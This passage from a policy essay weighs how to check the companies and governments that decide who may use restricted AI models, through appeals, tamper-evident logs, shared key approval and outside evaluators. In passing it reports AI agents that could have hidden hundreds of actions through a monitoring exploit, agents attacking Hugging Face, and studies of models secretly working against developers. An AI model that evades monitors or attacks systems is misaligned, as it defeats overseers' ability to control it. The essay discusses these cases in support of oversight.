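| Strategic planning | Rivals can plan against one another | The holders may outmanoeuvre everyone else |

The argument that access controls concentrate power is weakest for pathogen research, because giving a few thousand vetted virologists a better laboratory assistant doesn't threaten constitutional government. A short restriction on tools that find software flaws makes sense while defenders repair the most important flaws, but a long one leaves excluded organisations exposed to the people who have access. Restricting surveillance and strategy tools for the public but not the state could easily be worse than having no restriction.

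This sorting is imperfect because general reasoning helps with all four capabilities and developers can't yet separate them cleanly. But it implies that filtering a few subjects concentrates much less power than withholding a whole model. For instance, the public Fable 5.2 seems to have given anyone with an account most of the capabilities of the restricted Mythos 5.2.

The wider gap is between the models developers use themselves, such as the in-house research model in OpenAI's July tests, and the models they have released. A developer that uses a much stronger general model for six months before releasing it has an advantage in research, planning and hacking. Vetting customers doesn't reduce that advantage, because customers don't have access to the model yet.

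## What could hold the gatekeepers in check?

Checks on gatekeepers have to cover both whom they turn away and how they use the models. A wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, who knows about it and can complain. But if insiders misuse a model that nobody else has, they may put everyone at risk, and outsiders may not find out in time.

### Remedies for a wrongful refusal

| Remedy | What it prevents | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
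|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Secret or shifting standards | A regulator or auditor | The criteria are too vague to bind anyone |
| Written reasons | Refusals that nobody can contest | A regulator or court | The gatekeeper sends everyone the same stock phrase |
| Appeal | Mistakes and grudges | An independent tribunal | The answer comes too late |
| A ban on discriminating against competitors | Using safety to weaken rivals | A competition authority | There are too few cases to prove a pattern |
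| Vetting by a body that sells no AI | A commercial conflict of interest | The legislature that sets up the body | Officials refuse too many people to protect themselves |
| Release to everyone after a fixed delay | Permanent privilege | A regulator, through a legal deadline | The capability is still too dangerous at the deadline |

Published criteria are useful if applicants can predict from them whether they will be approved. "A hospital security team that has passed an outside audit" is fairly clear, while "trusted partners", the phrase in Trump's June order, could mean almost anyone. Attackers can read the criteria too, so a gatekeeper would have to publish what evidence it wants but not how it detects forgeries.

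Someone who doesn't know why they were refused can't correct a mistake. Anthropic was in this position in June, when it said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view of Fable 5, according to Greenberg Traurig. American lenders generally have to give rejected applicants the main reasons, and an AI developer could do the same. If the full reasons would help a fraudster, the developer could give the applicant a summary and send the whole file to the appeal tribunal.

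The tribunal would need the power to order access and would have to act quickly. If a comparable open-weight model appears after four months, an applicant who wins an appeal after three benefits for only one month. Temporary access to a weaker tier during an appeal would reduce the harm from delay. Anthropic already does something similar by giving qualifying organisations Defense access while it considers them for its Red Team tier.

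Discrimination against competitors is hard to prove in a small programme. Suppose a developer admits 80% of the qualified applicants that don't compete with it, but only 10 of 20 qualified rivals. If it treated everyone alike, it would admit 10 or fewer of the rivals only about 0.3% of the time, so a competition authority would have good grounds to investigate. But if there were only four rivals and it admitted two, the evidence would be much weaker, because a developer that treated everyone alike would admit two or fewer 18% of the time. The authority would then have to compare individual applications, which it can do only if the developer keeps records of its refusals.

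Having a body that sells no AI do the vetting would remove the conflict of interest but could make refusals more common. An official may lose their job for approving someone who later carries out an attack, but is unlikely to be blamed for turning down a hospital. If developers could choose among several such bodies and paid their fees, the bodies would instead have an incentive to approve whomever the developers wanted.

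A fixed delay avoids most of these problems because nobody has to judge individual applicants. A law could require developers to open a restricted model to everyone after six months unless they persuade an outside body that it is still too dangerous. A delay suits tools that find software flaws, because the software's owners can use the time to fix them, but it doesn't suit detailed help with pathogens. It also wouldn't end privileged access. A developer that launches a stronger model every four months would always have at least one under restriction, though no customer would be more than six months behind.

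A company could adopt any of these rules voluntarily, but it could also drop them when they became expensive.

### Limits on the people inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), like *AI-Enabled Coups*, addresses the risk from insiders. It describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and gradually uses it to gain power. An appeals tribunal would do nothing about this, because nobody has been refused access.

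One safeguard is a log that the company can't secretly alter. Each record $r_t$ goes through a hash function $H$, which turns it into a short fingerprint together with the previous fingerprint:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t).$$

The company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. If the executive later edits a record, every fingerprint after that record changes and no longer matches the outsider's copies. The outsider doesn't need to see the records unless there is an investigation.

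This protects only what gets into the log. The executive could run a copy of the model on unlogged computers, so an inspector would also have to compare the logged work with how much the company's chips were used. Even systems meant to watch everything can have gaps. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the patches. An insider who directs agents could presumably use a similar gap.

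A company could also require several people to approve the most dangerous uses. It could encrypt the unrestricted model and split the key among five people so that any three can unlock it. If one approver would agree to an abuse 1% of the time, three who decide independently would all agree only once in a million. But if the chief executive appoints all the approvers and they do as they are told, the chance is still about 1%. At least three of the five would therefore have to be people the chief executive can't dismiss, so that the others are too few to unlock the model. Shared approval also fails if an engineer keeps an unencrypted copy for convenience.

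Another rule would make insiders work under the same restrictions as customers. Employees would use the filtered model by default and apply for wider access, stating a purpose and accepting an end date. This would prevent casual use of privileged access, but safety testers would need an exemption because they have to remove the safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The exemption should cover a particular test in an isolated environment rather than give the tester a permanently unrestricted account.

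In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, write that refusal into government contracts, and check models for secret loyalties. Developers should protect versions without guardrails from unauthorised use, disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share strong capabilities with several independent parties. Governments, they say, should make these steps compulsory and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Governments should also buy military AI from more than one supplier, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers require it.

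Checking for secret loyalties matters little if a tool really has no aims, but the other measures still apply. Sharing capabilities while restricting public access makes more sense if the developer shares them with institutions that can resist one another, such as a legislature's security office and an outside evaluator. Giving the same model to ten agencies under one president would do little good.

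Refusals have become legally risky too. The September appeals ruling counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design. Under that reading, the Pentagon could arguably call a company a supply chain risk because its model won't help with a coup. Laws requiring such refusals would have to protect companies that comply.

### A hospital abroad

Suppose a public hospital in Portugal applies to use a restricted American model to look for flaws in its patient-records system. The application is genuine and the hospital has a competent security team, but the gatekeeper refuses. What happens next depends on who made that decision.

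For illustration, say that any single decision-maker wrongly refuses 20% of honest hospitals and wrongly admits 10% of attackers. If four companies decide independently, the hospital fails everywhere only $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$ of the time. But an attacker can also apply to all four, and gets in somewhere with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

A public body might make no better first decisions but be required to hear appeals. If its appeals tribunal corrects three quarters of the wrongful refusals but also admits 5% of the attackers who appeal, the body ends up refusing 5% of honest hospitals and admitting 14.5% of attackers.

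| Who decides | Honest hospitals refused | Attackers admitted | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 20% | 10% | Speed and tight control of the model | Every applicant, if the company is careless or hostile |
| Four companies, independently | 0.16% | 34% | Applicants whom one company dislikes | The public, because the most lenient company sets the standard |
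| A public body under statute | 5% | 14.5% | The right to reasons and an appeal | Anyone the government wants to exclude |

The figures for four companies assume that the companies' refusals are independent, which is doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check identities, so a hospital administrator whose passport Persona can't read might fail at both. The companies could also learn of each other's refusals and copy them.

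The figures for the public body are based on the assumption that it judges each hospital on its merits. If the government bars foreigners, the body refuses every Portuguese hospital, however good the hospital's procedures are. Something similar happened in June to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that ENISA was cut off while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept preview access. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use this leverage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The leverage is real, although Gomez runs a competitor and gains if customers feel that way.

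A government may also have a bad reason to refuse access. An intelligence service that hopes to read Portuguese officials' medical records would not want the hospital to find its own security flaws. The statute could forbid the public body to consider that interest, but the service might classify the evidence, and a foreign hospital might have no right to sue. Courts have sometimes stopped the US government, as when Anthropic won an order blocking a ban on federal use of its technology. But Anthropic is a large American company with expensive lawyers, and it has also lost in court.

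Independent companies give some protection against such a government if at least one of them is willing and able to refuse its demands. In June the government cut off Anthropic's best models and, within two weeks, got OpenAI to restrict a release, so four American companies might protect the hospital no better than one would. A supplier in another country or an open-weight model would make the hospital safer, but would also give attackers more options.

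The least flawed arrangement is probably several companies making their own decisions under a statute. The law would require published criteria and written reasons, let foreign applicants appeal, and give no official a general power to choose customers. Portugal's cybersecurity authority could vouch for the hospital to a company that can't easily check a Portuguese institution. This system would still let in more attackers than a single strict gatekeeper, so it suits tools that deal with software flaws better than tools that deal with pathogens.

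### What exists in December 2026

The White House Accord has more layers of oversight than any other current arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. CNA reports that at the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to "aim" to have this committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due the same day, but the auditors meant to check those controls are due a month earlier.

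The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the September meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

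The accord's controls concern what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems, but not who gets access. An auditor reviewing controls against biological weapons might reasonably check whether vetting lets attackers through, but nothing in the accord would lead the auditor to check whether vetting wrongly excludes a hospital.

OpenAI gave more detail on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

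| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

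These are real investigations by credible groups, and some cover unreleased models. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to say how the redactions affect its conclusions. Two earlier reviews had worse terms. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer pilot that found the monitoring exploit, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a summary, and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

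Sam Altman had promised more in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also finds they fall well short of the pledge. For instance, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

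Two parts of the agreements come close to covering the gatekeeper's decisions. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion by the models OpenAI uses internally, but not for misconduct by executives. Transluce may return in early 2027 and learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. Those decisions concern whether and when to release it, and don't seem to include which applicants OpenAI admits. This omission is consistent with OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that test claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards.

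The US government's testers are in a weak position to fill the gap. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

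Being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, as some people think, but the same White House has chosen customers for AI models and is fighting Anthropic in court. Testers who depend on the White House would find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed it, or to say that a model it wanted to block was safe. Nothing reported about the centre suggests that it reviews refusals of access.

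State governments can act without the president. In the week OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued the company over the Hugging Face incident and what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 cases. Lawsuits like this could punish a gatekeeper that is careless with its own agents, but California's suit isn't about whom OpenAI turned away.

### Does every check add another gatekeeper?

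A sceptic can say these remedies only move the problem. The vetting body decides who gets access, the keyholders decide what the developer may do, and someone has to choose the members of the tribunal. Evaluators may also get the dangerous capability. METR, for example, received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its June tests, apparently without the usual guardrails. A leader who fears that a rival will use AI to seize power could also install loyal supervisors at every developer and call this protection against a coup.

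A person who can stop or expose an abuse needn't be able to commit it. An auditor can read the logs and embarrass the company without being able to run its model. Any three of the five keyholders can block a dangerous use by refusing, but no single keyholder can start one. A tribunal can admit a hospital that the company refused but can't search the hospital's network. If different people hold these powers, anyone who wants to abuse the model has to corrupt several of them, and they have separate employers and reasons to report each other.

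Requiring several people to agree makes wrongful refusals more likely. If five people must all approve a hospital's access, many good hospitals will be refused. Vetoes are therefore better suited to the gatekeeper's own most dangerous uses, where delay usually does less harm than abuse. For outside applicants, a second body should mainly be able to overturn refusals, and only for capabilities where admitting a few more attackers is tolerable.

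Some remedies give little or no power to a new gatekeeper. Published criteria, written reasons and a fixed release date reduce the existing gatekeeper's discretion. Tamper-evident logs need an outsider to keep their fingerprints, but this gives the outsider almost no power. A legislature worried about creating new gatekeepers could start with these remedies.

Dividing power this way works only if the people who hold each power are independent of one another. If a president can direct the testers, choose the early customers, cut off a company's foreign users and punish it for refusing military work, an auditor, a keyholder and a tribunal that all owe their positions to that president cannot act as separate checks.
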